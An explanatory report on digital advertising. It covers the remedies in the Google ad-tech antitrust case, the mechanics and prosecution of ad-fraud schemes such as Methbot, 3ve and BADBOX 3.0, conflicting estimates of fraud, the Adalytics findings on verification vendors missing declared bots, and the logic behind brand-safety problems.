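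A slide from the Department of Justice shows an AdX bid of $0.92 beside a deal that a publisher had sold directly at $0.91. Lowering the bid or raising the direct price by two cents would change which ad the reader sees.

The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that makes DFP's final choice of ad, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. Brinkema refused all three requests on 2 September 2026, as PPC Land reported in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). The court unsealed her explanation on 16 September. According to the National Law Review, she found that lawful causes, such as demand from advertisers who came to Google through its search engine, had contributed substantially to its position. The government had not found a buyer for AdX. Moving comparable systems had taken five to eight years, whereas Google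 could change its conduct within 15 months.

Instead, she ordered Google to change how it runs its products. The order bans First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules for sales through exchanges. Google must also let rival ad servers receive AdX bids on the same terms as DFP, and connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, open-source software that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges. An expert for the government estimated that ending the Unified Pricing Rules alone would cut the AdX fee from 20% to about 16.6%, so the publisher would receive about 83.4 cents of a $1.00 bid instead of 80. That estimate depends on publishers using their new freedom to favour cheaper exchanges.

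Google must also supply documents explaining how DFP selects ads, along with a data file for each ad it serves. The file lists the candidate prices, any adjustments Google made to them and the reason the winning ad won. A publisher could analyze the files with its own software to check whether Google's exchange wins more often than its prices justify. In a November 2025 brief, Google had offered publishers data on DFP's final choice as an alternative to publishing the code.

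Advertisers get less from the ruling. The court imposed nothing on DV360, the DSP that Google sells to large advertisers, so the order does not let the shoe company see the whole chain. The Department of Justice (2026) notes that Google also promised that AdWords, its tool for smaller advertisers, would not discriminate against other exchanges when it bids.

In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, Montoya (2026) argues that the ruling changes little. She notes that Google had repeatedly replaced one disputed policy with another, and that the order lasts six years instead of the 15 the government wanted. Brinkema answered that courts presume companies will obey their orders, and that a monitor with access to Google's source code and staff can check whether Google does.

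None of this was in force by mid-November 2026. In early October, Google and the Justice Department still disagreed about how long Google should have to comply and who should do the monitoring (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight*). They were still working through the final judgment in November, and Google planned to appeal against the April 2025 ruling, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Google also planned to ask a New York court to postpone a trial set for April in a private lawsuit over the same business (Perlman, 2026, *Google Will Seek To Pause Ad Tech Case For DOJ Appeal*). The Justice Department has said only that it is considering its options.

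The European Commission had reached a similar view of Google's conduct in September 2025, when it fined the company €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising technology over competitors' products.

Closed platforms avoid the chain of fees, but their advertisers still depend on auction rules they can't inspect. In the week of Brinkema's order, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it secretly inflated auction prices for ads in its search results. Amazon "strongly disagrees," according to Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case*.

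## How does ad fraud work, and how much of it is there?

The intermediaries' fees pay for software that does some work, but ad fraud takes money from the same budget and gives the advertiser nothing. Fraudsters sell impressions that no person will see, or that run in a different place from the one the buyer paid for. This works because the shoe company's DSP relies on the bid request, and the seller supplies most of the information in it.

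Most published figures measure invalid traffic (IVT), a category broader than fraud that covers any activity that does not belong in the count of real impressions or clicks. The Media Rating Council, which accredits audience measurement in the United States, divides IVT into general and sophisticated types, according to *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a study by Adalytics, a firm that investigates ad placements for advertisers. Software can catch general invalid traffic by checking lists, such as those of known data-centre addresses or bots that identify themselves. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes deeper analysis to detect, often because a bot passes for an ordinary user.

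Some invalid traffic is not fraud. For example, a search engine's crawler can cause an ad to load without anyone intending to cheat. Fraud can also happen without bots, such as when a seller bills for ads it never served. Sites built only to carry ads are a separate problem, and most of them are legal.

### What fraudsters lie about

The simplest kind of ad fraud fakes the visitor. A program, or bot, can load a web page just as a person can, and whoever controls the page earns money from each ad the bot loads. Bots in data centres are fairly easy to catch by their internet addresses, so careful operators disguise the addresses.

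In domain spoofing, a seller with space on an unknown site, which would sell for little, writes the name of a well-known newspaper or app into the bid request. The audience can still be real. In the Camu operation, publishers of pirated films and games sold ads beside that content and hid the addresses where the ads ran, according to AdExchanger's *How HUMAN Uncovered A Scam Serving 2.5 Billion Ads Per Day*. The figure in that headline is the peak number of bid requests.

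A request also offers an ad space of a certain size, and the DSP assumes that an ad placed there will appear on a screen. Marc Dhalluin, whose South African company TruthsetsOnline.com analyses ad traffic, told the news site ITWeb that some sellers stack several ads behind a visible one or load ads into spaces of zero by zero pixels. HUMAN Security, a fraud-detection company, found a large operation of this kind and named it VASTFLUX. The fraudsters hid code in ads, and the code stacked dozens of video ads where the user couldn't see them. It ran in apps on nearly 11 million devices.

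Infected devices help with all of these lies. Malware on somebody's phone or television box can load ads in the background, so the request carries a genuine home internet address. In the PARETO operation, according to HUMAN Security, nearly a million infected Android phones and other mobile devices posed as smart TVs and similar equipment, sending an average of 650 million ad requests a day in the names of more than 6,000 TV apps.

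On connected TV (CTV), a fraudster may not need a device. Streaming services often use server-side ad insertion, in which a server joins the ads to the programme before sending it to the viewer. The server also reports which television is receiving the stream. HUMAN Security (2026) reported that sellers in the NewsJunkie operation made up the device, the app and the address on their own servers. Many TV ads arrive without JavaScript, which detection software uses to inspect a browser, so there is less evidence to contradict a false report.

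To get paid, the people behind these schemes need accounts with exchanges or ad networks, because an exchange sends money to the holder of the seller's account, whatever site the request names. Some set up companies that look like ordinary advertising firms.

### Methbot

Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian living in Bulgaria, ran an ad network called Media Methane. Other networks paid it to place ads, mostly video, on websites. Zhukov instead rented more than 2,000 servers in data centres and had them load the ads on blank pages, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* (2021). The servers' ad requests listed more than 6,000 real publishers, including The New York Times, as the sites where the ads would appear.

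Zhukov's programmers made bots on the servers imitate people by moving a fake mouse, scrolling, stopping videos halfway, accepting cookies and appearing to be logged in to Facebook. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them under the names of American internet providers, so that they would appear to belong to homes if a buyer looked them up.

White Ops exposed the scheme in December 2016, named it Methbot and estimated that it made $3 million to $5 million a day. To get that figure, White Ops multiplied the number of ads Methbot could show in a day by an assumed price of $13 per thousand (Krebs on Security, 2016). For 200 to 400 million ads, that gives $2.6 million to $5.2 million. The estimate is therefore what Methbot could have earned if it had sold every ad at that price.

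AdExchanger's *White Ops Blows The Lid Off A $1 Billion-Plus Russian Botnet* got its headline figure by extending the daily figure over a year, although Methbot had grown to full size only that autumn. In *Russian cybergang scored millions in fake-ad scam*, Arbel (2016) wrote more cautiously that brands might have lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A jury convicted Zhukov of fraud and money laundering in May 2021, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million. Prosecutors proved a loss of more than $7 million from September 2014 to December 2016, an average of about $8,000 a day. White Ops' estimate described the peak, but even if the whole loss had fallen in the last 80 days, it would have averaged under $90,000 a day, about a thirtieth of White Ops' lower figure.

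The assumed price explains part of the gap. Trial evidence showed that Zhukov faked "billions" of ad views, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Russian Cybercriminal Convicted of Defrauding American Companies of Millions of Dollars*. Even if that meant only two billion, the $7 million works out to about $3.50 per thousand views, far less than the assumed $13. The rest of the gap probably comes from ads that Methbot could have shown but never sold. The $7 million is a minimum, since prosecutors had to prove the payments they counted, but the uncounted payments would have to be enormous for the estimate to be right.

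### 3ve

In November 2018 the same prosecutors charged eight men over Methbot and a second scheme, 3ve (pronounced "Eve"). One of them, Sergey Ovsyannikov, allegedly took part in both.

The 3ve ad fraud scheme used other people's computers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, the defendants had access to more than 1.7 million machines infected with malware. Their servers first checked whether security companies had already flagged a machine. A hidden browser on the machine then downloaded a fake web page and loaded ads onto it without the owner noticing. Because the machines had real home IP addresses, the defendants didn't have to forge the addresses' registrations.

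White Ops (2018) reported that the ad fraud operation 3ve generated 3 to 12 billion bid requests a day and counterfeited more than 10,000 websites. Google (2018), which helped shut it down, warned that more requests did not necessarily mean more transactions that advertisers would pay for.

The indictment alleged that businesses paid more than $29 million between December 2015 and October 2018, or about $27,000 a day. This sum covers only one of the three branches of 3ve that Google described, so it should not be divided by the request counts for the whole operation. The Methbot figure, by contrast, is a finding at trial.

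### BADBOX 3.0

On 18 November 2026 HUMAN Security announced the largest ad fraud operation yet by number of requests. Its *HUMAN Disrupts BADBOX 3.0, an Ad Fraud Operation* (2026) traces the operation to cheap television boxes, built in China and sold abroad, that run an uncertified version of Android. An infected box contacts the operators' server and downloads programs from a catalogue. Some programs request video ads in the name of a well-known streaming app and play them in a window the owner never sees. Others rent out the home's internet connection, so strangers' traffic appears to come from that household.

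The operation has survived earlier attempts to shut it down. HUMAN Security counted 74,000 infected devices in the first BADBOX, which it disrupted in 2023. *HUMAN Exposes BADBOX 2.0 Scheme* (2025) reported more than a million in the second version, and the company's later count passed 10 million. The third version reuses programs and a proxy network from the earlier ones.

At its peak, BADBOX 3.0 sent about 40 billion bid requests a day, more than 4% of all the CTV requests HUMAN observed. This implies that HUMAN saw nearly a trillion CTV requests a day, or more than 100 for every person on Earth. People watch fewer ads than that because most requests lead to no sale and several can describe the same ad break.

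A request becomes a loss only if a buyer wins the auction, the exchange bills for the ad and the advertiser gets no refund. Digiday's *The Rundown* works through an illustration. If buyers fill 0.5% of the requests and the seller receives $3 per thousand impressions, then

40 billion × 0.005 = 200 million impressions,

200 million ÷ 1,000 × $3 = $600,000 a day.

Advertisers would have paid more than that, perhaps $800,000, if fees took a quarter of their money. Shailin Dhar, a partner at Futureproof TMT, put the average fill rate in the TV supply his firm has audited since 2024 at about 2%, which would raise the $600,000 to $2.4 million. He expected fraudulent apps on cheap devices to fall well below that average, and he stressed that the calculation is not evidence of what BADBOX earned. Other people in the trade told Digiday that the loss could have reached millions of dollars a day. HUMAN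 could not supply a figure.

Dhar also guessed that there was about a 90% chance that at least one comparable operation was running undiscovered. The history of BADBOX makes this easy to believe.

### ads.txt

Methbot could sell fake space on The New York Times because buyers had no easy way to find out who was entitled to sell the site's real space. In 2017 IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt (for Authorized Digital Sellers), a public text file that a publisher posts at a standard place on its own site to list those sellers. Each line gives the name of an exchange, an account number there, and whether the account belongs to the publisher or to a reseller.

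Suppose the newspaper's file lists account 1234 on a certain exchange, and the shoe company's DSP has already downloaded the file. If a request names the newspaper but comes from account 9876, the DSP declines to bid. An impostor gains nothing by copying the number 1234, because the exchange would then pay the newspaper. A companion file, app-ads.txt, does the same for apps, and exchanges publish lists of the sellers they pay in files called sellers.json.

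Ads.txt blocks domain spoofing, Methbot's main method, if the publisher keeps its file accurate and the buyer checks it. How much spoofing it has prevented is hard to measure because prevented sales leave no losses to record. It did not end spoofing at once, as 3ve ran for more than a year after ads.txt was introduced.

The apps behind BADBOX 3.0's ad requests are missing from the app-ads.txt and sellers.json files of the apps they imitate, where those files exist, according to Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners’ home internet* (2026). Buyers who required a match would have refused these requests. Some of the 40 billion requests probably reached such buyers, which is another reason not to treat the total as a count of sales.

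The list does not prevent other kinds of fraud. If a bot visits the newspaper's real site, the ad sale still passes the check because the seller is authorised. The sale of a hidden ad in an authorised app passes for the same reason. Fraudsters can also publish a truthful list for a site they own. The people behind BADBOX 2.0 collected money through nearly 1,000 gaming sites full of ads, and ads.txt would not stop the owner of such a site from listing himself as its seller.

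### Why the estimates disagree

Nobody has payment records for the whole market, so every estimate starts from a sample. The ANA put invalid traffic at 0.1% of spending in the second quarter of 2026. Lunio, which sells protection against fake clicks, found that 8.51% of paid clicks were invalid. Fraudlogix's *The State of Ad Fraud 2026* (2026) put the rate at 20.64% of impressions.

| Source | Estimate | What it counts | Sample | Commercial interest |
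|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANA | 0.1% of spending | Money spent on impressions identified as invalid | Logs of advertisers in its benchmark, Q2 2026 | Trade body for advertisers; its partner Fiducia sells log matching |
| Lunio | 8.51% of paid clicks | Bots, scraping, fake engagement and accidental clicks | 2.7 billion clicks on six ad platforms, August 2024 to July 2025, with Lunio's blocking switched off | Sells blocking |
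| Fraudlogix | 20.64% of impressions | Impressions with "risk signals," including use of a VPN or proxy | 105.7 billion impressions from its own sensors, 2025 | Sells detection to exchanges, DSPs and publishers |
| Global totals in circulation | $50–100 billion a year | Anything from bots to all wasted clicks | No common sample; some apply one rate to all ad spending | Come from protection vendors, a research firm and a trade body |

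The ANA's rate is the only one based on money actually spent, so it is the most relevant to a buyer. It probably understates fraud in the wider market, because it covers companies that cared enough about their supply chains to collect the logs. It also includes only detected fraud. In the same quarter, the better-performing advertisers spent 10.4% of their money on impressions that the software could not measure, and the worse-performing ones spent 22.7%. The ANA puts these impressions in a separate category, so the 0.1% excludes any fraud among them. Connected TV, where detection has the least data to work with, made up 41.6% of the spending.

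Lunio's sample comes mostly from search engines and social networks, so it is weak evidence about real-time bidding. Its rates range from 5.21% on Google Search to 24.20% on TikTok. Google's display network, at 12.02%, is the closest match to the shoe company's banner ads. Lunio counts accidental taps on a phone screen the same way it counts clicks from a botnet. It then multiplies its average rate by $740 billion, the expected worldwide spending on digital ads, to estimate that $63 billion was lost. This calculation treats every ad as if it were bought by the click and the sampled accounts as if they were representative. Advanced Television's *$63bn lost to IVT across digital advertising in 2025* (2026) describes the $63 billion as money wasted on "bot traffic and ad fraud," although the figure includes accidental clicks.

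Fraudlogix's definition is wider still in one way, because a person who uses a VPN for privacy can count as invalid. Its rates also differ greatly by country: 0.85% in Belgium, 3.01% in Germany, 23.69% in the United States and 61.37% in Nigeria. Some of the difference may be real, since advertisers pay high prices to reach Americans, which gives fraudsters good reason to pose as them. But the worldwide average depends heavily on how many impressions the sensors collect in each country. The rate in Fraudlogix's *Ad Fraud Statistics & Research* for the first quarter of 2026 is lower, at 18.12%.

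Fraudlogix estimates a $37 billion loss by applying its worldwide rate of suspicious impressions, 20.64%, to about $180 billion of American ad spending. This assumes that suspicious impressions cost as much as good ones and that buyers pay for both equally often. Fraudlogix warns that the actual loss depends on refunds and on the advertiser's checks.

Pixalate, a second vendor, gives similar rates in its *Q2 2025 Global Ad Fraud Benchmarks Report*, with 19% for the web, 29% for mobile apps and 18% for connected TV, based on more than 120 billion impressions, mostly from open auctions. Two companies finding roughly a fifth is some evidence that a lot of open-auction traffic looks wrong to this kind of software, but it doesn't show how much of that traffic is fraudulent.

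Much ad traffic is hard to classify. In one campaign of 6.6 million impressions, Dhalluin's company confirmed 41% as fraudulent, which requires at least three suspicious signs, and 12% as legitimate. The other 47% was not confirmed as either. The fraud rate would be 41% if those impressions were counted as legitimate and 88% if they were counted as fraudulent. The company makes its money from finding fraud, which could bias its figures upward.

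Global totals are the least useful numbers on ad fraud. ITWeb reports that US senator Mark Warner, in a letter to the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, cited an estimate of $84 billion in fraud in a $700 billion market. The estimate came from Fraud Blocker, which sells software against fake clicks. Adalytics quotes a World Federation of Advertisers forecast that fraud would pass $50 billion by 2025. It also quotes the ANA citing Juniper Research, which estimated losses of $51 million a day in 2019 and expected $100 billion a year by 2023. The 2019 figure is less than $19 billion a year, so Juniper was forecasting a fivefold rise in four years, and nobody has shown that it happened.

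Large advertisers who collect their logs probably lose well under 1% of their spending to fraud that their software can identify. They know much less about the tenth to nearly a quarter of their money that goes to impressions the software can't measure. An advertiser who buys in open auctions without checks should expect to lose a far larger share. The vendors' figure of about a fifth is the share of traffic that looks suspicious, and it is a poor guide to how much buyers spend on that traffic. Fraud rates also vary between companies. Adalytics cites a 2017 ANA study of 49 advertisers, one of which had reportedly served 37% of its campaign to bots.

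None of these figures sets an upper limit on fraud. If a fake impression passes every check, the logs record it as real, and the ANA's method counts the money as well spent.

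## Why do paid verification services let bots through?

Verification companies, which sell software that looks for bots, provide many of the checks that a fake impression has to pass. The best known are DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security. In March 2025 Adalytics published evidence that ads from thousands of brands had gone to bots for years, and that some of those bots had openly identified themselves. DoubleVerify replied that it had caught the bots after the ads ran and removed them from the count advertisers pay for. Both accounts can be true, because vendors sell one service that checks for bots before the bid and another that checks after the ad has loaded.

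### Before the bid and after the ad

With a pre-bid filter, the shoe company's DSP compares each bid request with the vendor's data on known sources of bots and declines to bid if it finds a match. The vendor builds this data from earlier ads and web pages that carried its code. The DSP may keep a copy of the list, which the vendor updates every few minutes, or query the vendor about each request. HUMAN said in 2021 that it answered most queries within 10 milliseconds.

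Post-bid detection relies on code delivered with the ad. When the ad loads, the code records the visitor's IP address and user agent, a line of text in which a browser or bot identifies itself. If the vendor decides that the visitor was a bot, it doesn't count the impression as valid, but the DSP has already bought the impression by then.

Advertisers don't automatically get their money back when a vendor leaves an impression out of its count. Suppose the shoe company buys a million impressions at the ANA's average price of $4.42 per thousand, and the vendor finds that 5,000 went to bots. The DSP's records show $4,420 of advertising, and the vendor's count supports a refund claim of $22.10. Somebody at the agency has to compare the two counts and ask for the refund. Ad buyers rarely do so because vendors report so few bots, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in DoubleVerify's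 published reply to the newspaper.

HUMAN sells its pre-bid service to DSPs and exchanges. DoubleVerify and IAS sell theirs to advertisers, who switch on the filter in their DSP's settings. Both companies also have products for publishers. *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DoubleVerify charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand impressions. In the third quarter of 2026 the company earned $117.6 million from checks before purchase, $69.1 million from measuring ads that advertisers bought directly, and $18.9 million from platforms and publishers checking their own ad space. Those sums include services other than bot detection, such as checks for unsuitable content. Revenue from advertisers grew 9% because DoubleVerify measured 11% more ads, while its average fee fell 2%.

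### What accreditation certifies

Vendors advertise that the Media Rating Council (MRC) has accredited them. Its standard, the *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020), requires every accredited digital measurement company to remove general invalid traffic, the kind that lists can catch, after ads have run. Accreditation for detecting sophisticated invalid traffic is optional. Each company pays independent accountants to audit it every year, which Adalytics says costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars.

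The MRC responded to Adalytics in April 2025 with a statement, *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid*, which lists what it had and had not accredited. DoubleVerify, HUMAN and IAS were all accredited to detect both kinds of invalid traffic after an ad ran. Only DoubleVerify and HUMAN were accredited for pre-bid detection, and IAS was due to submit its pre-bid product for audit that year. The MRC had not audited the tools that IAS and DoubleVerify sell to publishers, or Scibids, DoubleVerify's software for choosing placements.

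The MRC does not require pre-bid filtering and discourages careless use of it. If an ad fails to appear, the person running the bot learns that the bot was detected. He can then send out many versions and keep the ones that still receive ads. He learns nothing if the impression is removed from the count later. The MRC also worries that pre-bid filtering hides which sites attract the most bots, since filtered bots don't appear in the reports. It accepts that these risks are small for bots already on public lists, and notes that any DSP, exchange or publisher can use the lists without hiring a vendor.

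When the MRC audits a pre-bid product, it checks that the vendor's data are accurate and available, but not whether a DSP uses them. It also cannot see who bills whom for what. The MRC writes that "a material amount" of sophisticated invalid traffic very likely goes undetected. So a vendor can pass every audit while its customers' ads still reach bots.

### The Adalytics study

Researchers studying ad fraud usually have to guess which visitors are bots. Adalytics avoided this by using records of visits that were certain to be automated, from three organisations that run web-crawling bots for harmless reasons. Each record lists what a page loaded, including the ads, and code inside an ad often shows which DSP and exchange handled it. The records total more than a petabyte and cover more than seven years and two million websites.

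| Bot operator | Purpose | Does the bot identify itself? | Visits that IAS's publisher tool marked as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Records how web pages are built | Yes | 16% or 17% |
| URLScan.io | Scans pages for security threats | Usually not | 77% |
| Unnamed company | Crawls the web for various purposes | No | Not reported |

HTTP Archive's bot should be easy to catch. Its user agent contains "PTST", which has been on IAB Tech Lab's list of known bots since 2013, and it runs from Google Cloud data centres whose addresses Google publishes. OpenRTB's guidance recommends that exchanges and bidders reject known bots by their user agents. The bot still received ads from large companies and government agencies.

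Some ads also contained encoded text that seems to list the services the advertiser paid for. A US Navy recruiting ad that was shown to URLScan's bot on msn.com in June 2023 included the phrase "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance." The Trade Desk, a DSP, had bought the space through Index Exchange, which had announced that HUMAN's technology protected all its ad space.

The percentages for IAS come from a tool that publishers install on their pages to label each visitor as valid or invalid. Adalytics gives the figure for HTTP Archive as 17% in its summary and 16% in its results. The URLScan sample covers more than 1,200 sites between 2019 and 2024. The tool's labels were inconsistent. HTTP Archive's bot visited the Washington Post's site every month from January 2022 to August 2024, and IAS labeled it as human in 22 of those 32 months. During one URLScan visit to a Swiss news site, the page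 queried IAS 57 times, and IAS labeled the visitor a bot 40 times and human 17 times.

Bots sometimes received ads even when the tool had labeled them correctly. In April 2023 the tool identified URLScan's bot on Tripadvisor's Singapore site, but the bot still received an Air New Zealand ad, whose code listed a charge for IAS's own bot filter. The publisher's tool and the advertiser's filter are separate products, and the study does not establish how they interacted in this case.

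Adalytics did not measure how many ads go to bots overall. It also did not assign fault, because one company may correctly identify a bot and another may ignore the warning. It cautioned that the text inside an ad can mislead readers about who paid for it. According to the summary, clients' log files and invoices suggested that advertisers had paid for ads served to declared bots, but the results section uses only public data, so readers cannot check the invoices. The 16% and 77% are rates for a publisher tool that nobody had accredited, so they are not the failure rate of the filter that the shoe company would buy.

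### The replies

DoubleVerify wrote that it had correctly identified the bot in every example it saw before publication. It said known bots account for less than 0.03% of impressions with its pre-bid filter on, which is 75% to 98% fewer than without it. These figures imply that known bots make up at most 0.12% to 1.5% of unfiltered impressions. At $4.42 per thousand impressions, avoiding them would save an advertiser at most about half a cent to seven cents per thousand. In its lawsuit, DoubleVerify claims that the filter stops 99% of general invalid traffic, slightly above the range in its reply.

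The company also objected that URLScan does not declare itself. URLScan's chief executive, Johannes Gilger, confirmed that announcing the scanner "would defeat the purpose of the tool." According to Campaign Asia, DoubleVerify says that more than 90% of the examples depend on URLScan. Adalytics had stated in its methods that this bot often poses as an ordinary Chrome browser, so the objection applies more to accounts of the study that treated all the bots as declared. It still affects the evidence, because HTTP Archive is then the only one of the three bots that vendors should have caught from a list.

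DoubleVerify also alleges that at least 62 of the 115 screenshots presented as showing its customers' ads had no apparent connection to the company. If that is right, up to 53 of the screenshots did have one.

The Media Rating Council (MRC) instead argued that Adalytics had left out the parts of the standard that explain why filtering happens after the ad runs, and had never asked the MRC about them. A pre-bid product can work as certified and an ad can still reach a bot, because the DSP decides whether to act on the vendor's data. The MRC also said that some systems deliberately let the ad run and then leave it out of the count, which it thought might explain a large majority of the observations. But it had not tested the individual examples, and it urged the vendors to share how they had classified each one. The MRC noted that Adalytics competes with the companies it writes about, but credited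 its reports with encouraging more rigour.

These replies are more convincing about whether the vendors knew that the visitors were bots than about why an advertiser who pays for a filter before the bid should need a correction afterwards for a bot that identifies itself.

### How a declared bot gets past the filter

The best-supported explanation is that the filter never receives the bot's name. The user agent is an optional field in a bid request, and a DSP may not pass it on or compare it with the vendor's data. DoubleVerify acknowledges that some DSPs do not allow user-agent checks before the bid. Without that field, the filter lacks the "PTST" label and has to recognise the bot by its address or some other sign.

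Buyers may not know this. A source on the buying side told AdExchanger that The Trade Desk's connection for outside software could not exclude impressions by user agent. Yet AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* reports that The Trade Desk's own settings page described the IAS filter as working at the user-agent level. The Trade Desk replied only that it combines its own tools with its partners' and reviews their performance.

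AdExchanger's sources, most of them anonymous, suggested other explanations. A former IAS employee claimed to have seen the company run its detection code on only half of traffic. The MRC says that none of the services it accredits uses sampling, but IAS's pre-bid product was not among them. Vendors may also hesitate to block data-centre IP addresses because people who use VPNs share them, although HTTP Archive's bot does not share its addresses with VPN users. Outdated address records could explain why The Trade Desk and Index Exchange apparently aimed a Hershey's ad at Delaware when the bot was in Australia. A bot-detection specialist called the three years of inconsistent results "a detection failure" and thought none of these explanations could account for them.

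Bots that hide are harder to block, because a stricter filter also rejects more people. If 1% of a million visitors are bots, a filter that catches 80% of the bots but also rejects 2% of the people turns away 8,000 bots and 19,800 people. Publishers lose the revenue from those people, and the shoe company loses possible customers. For this reason, Antoine Vastel, a bot expert whom DoubleVerify consulted, called 80% a very good result.

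### Tests that other people ran

The 80% figure comes from a publisher that used DoubleVerify on its own websites. In November 2024, according to the Journal's article, the publisher wrote copies of URLScan's bot and sent them to its sites thousands of times. DoubleVerify missed 21% of the visits. DoubleVerify complained that the publisher had not declared the test and that nobody had told it which DSP was involved.

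An earlier experiment gave much worse results. In 2016 Shailin Dhar, the fraud researcher who later estimated what sellers could earn from BADBOX 3.0's traffic, bought a website and filled it with stolen content. He installed code from several verification vendors and paid for visits from a botnet. IAS recognised 17% of the bots. The person who sold Dhar the traffic said IAS had been lucky, since its usual rate was about 5%. The test is old and covered one batch of traffic on one site, and the seller had a reason to boast. Dhar's views have since been used to defend a vendor too. In 2025 DoubleVerify quoted him as saying that URLScan's bot does not declare itself as a bot and can solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to exclude bots.

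The tests involved different products, bots and years, so their results cannot be used to rank the vendors. In all of them, substantial numbers of bots that hide got through, and the MRC also accepts that this happens.

### DoubleVerify v. Adalytics

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025 for defamation, false advertising and related wrongs. Adalytics asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it an attempt by a large company to suppress free speech, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*. On 27 April 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang of the federal court in Maryland allowed most of the claims to proceed. He dismissed the claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relationships, but DoubleVerify may try to bring it again.

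The main claim is defamation by implication, which concerns true statements combined to suggest something false. DoubleVerify did not argue that most of the disputed sentences were literally untrue, and by its own 99% figure, some bots get past the filter. It argues that Adalytics ignored post-bid detection, leading readers to believe that customers regularly pay for ads shown to bots. Chuang found this reading plausible, partly because of the sentence about log files and invoices. The study's caveats did not protect Adalytics at this stage because none specifically disclaimed that implication (Tushnet, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*, 2026).

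Chuang had to assume that DoubleVerify's factual allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the study was accurate. He also expressed doubts, writing that the study reads more like an analysis of other companies' products than an advertisement for Adalytics. To win on false advertising, DoubleVerify will need evidence that Adalytics published the study to promote its own business, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. DoubleVerify also argued that its code might appear in the ads of customers who had not switched on the pre-bid filter, but it did not allege that there were a significant number of such customers. The argument looks even weaker for ads like the Navy's, whose code names the bot filter.

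Shareholders have also sued DoubleVerify, in a class action filed on 22 May 2025 and listed as ongoing that July (Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, 2025). It concerns more than bots. Labaton Keller Sucharow, the law firm that filed it, cites a 36% fall in the share price in February 2025, a month before the Adalytics study, after disappointing earnings and the loss of business from a large customer. The complaint in a separate suit, brought on the company's behalf, alleges that DoubleVerify overbilled customers for ads served to declared bots, according to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims*. That complaint cites Adalytics and the Journal, so it does not independently confirm either.

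### Who gains from a low rate

Advertisers pay for most verification. Platforms and publishers supplied about 9% of DoubleVerify's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The advertiser or its agency also chooses the vendor, but cannot easily judge how well the vendor detects bots, because a low reported bot rate can mean either that the campaign had few bots or that the vendor missed most of them.

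Nearly everyone benefits when verification services report few bots. The publisher, the exchange and the DSP keep their money, the agency has no refund to pursue, and the marketing staff who approved the campaign have nothing to explain. Jason White of the publisher Arena Group told AdExchanger that publishers lose the revenue when buyers demand refunds. HUMAN's pre-bid customers are the DSPs and exchanges themselves, whose income depends on completed sales.

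IAS's pricing also gives it a small incentive to filter less strictly. It charges for pre-bid filtering only when the bid wins, so it earns nothing from an impression it rejects. Usually the DSP spends the money on another impression that passes, and IAS collects its fee there. But IAS would lose fees if its filter were strict enough to leave part of the budget unspent.

Vendors do have reasons to find fraud. DoubleVerify estimates American losses to fraud at $70 billion, and a large threat helps to sell protection. The most persuasive sales pitch is that there is a lot of fraud in the market but very little in the customer's own campaign. Adalytics has the opposite interest, since each failure it exposes is a reason to hire it.

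Outsiders will soon have less information about the vendors' finances. A buyer took IAS private earlier in 2026. In November, Nielsen, the television ratings company, completed its $2.15 billion purchase of DoubleVerify, according to TheWrap's *Nielsen Closes $2.15 Billion DoubleVerify Acquisition*. The purchase ends the quarterly accounts that showed how much DoubleVerify charged and to whom.

Some publishers now filter out bots themselves. Arena Group blocks known bots and hires a separate bot-protection company, and White said it now withholds ads from about 40% of its traffic. If the shoe company's logs include user agents, it can search them for "PTST" and compare the results with its invoices. One DoubleVerify customer that shared its logs with AdExchanger found "PTST" in them.

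## How do ads end up beside harmful content?

A real person can see the shoe company's ad on a page the company would never have chosen, such as one that praises terrorism. Advertisers use two terms for avoiding this. Brand safety means keeping ads away from content that no advertiser should pay for, such as criminal or terrorist sites. Brand suitability means keeping a company's ads away from content that is wrong for that company, as when an airline avoids news about a plane crash. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives both definitions in its *Complaint* (2026) against three advertising agencies.

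### Why the software buys these placements

A DSP bases its bid mainly on the reader. For a shoe ad, the page affects the predicted chance of a sale, but usually less than whether the reader looked at shoes yesterday.

Suppose the reader who was worth $8 CPM on the newspaper's site later opens a wiki page that describes a murder in detail. The DSP might lower its prediction from 0.0002 to 0.00018, which makes the impression worth $7.20 CPM. If the newspaper's space costs $4 CPM and the wiki's costs $1, each dollar buys $2 of expected sales at the newspaper and $7.20 on the wiki. More of a limited budget will tend to go to the wiki.

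This calculation leaves out any damage to the shoe company's reputation. The DSP can't learn about that damage from its results, because it receives data when someone buys the shoes but not when a disgusted customer buys from a rival. Advertisers therefore use a separate rule to stop the DSP from bidding on harmful pages. If the rule allows a harmful site by mistake, the DSP keeps buying ad space there until somebody notices. The mistake doesn't show up in the agency's totals, where the site looks like a cheap source of customers.

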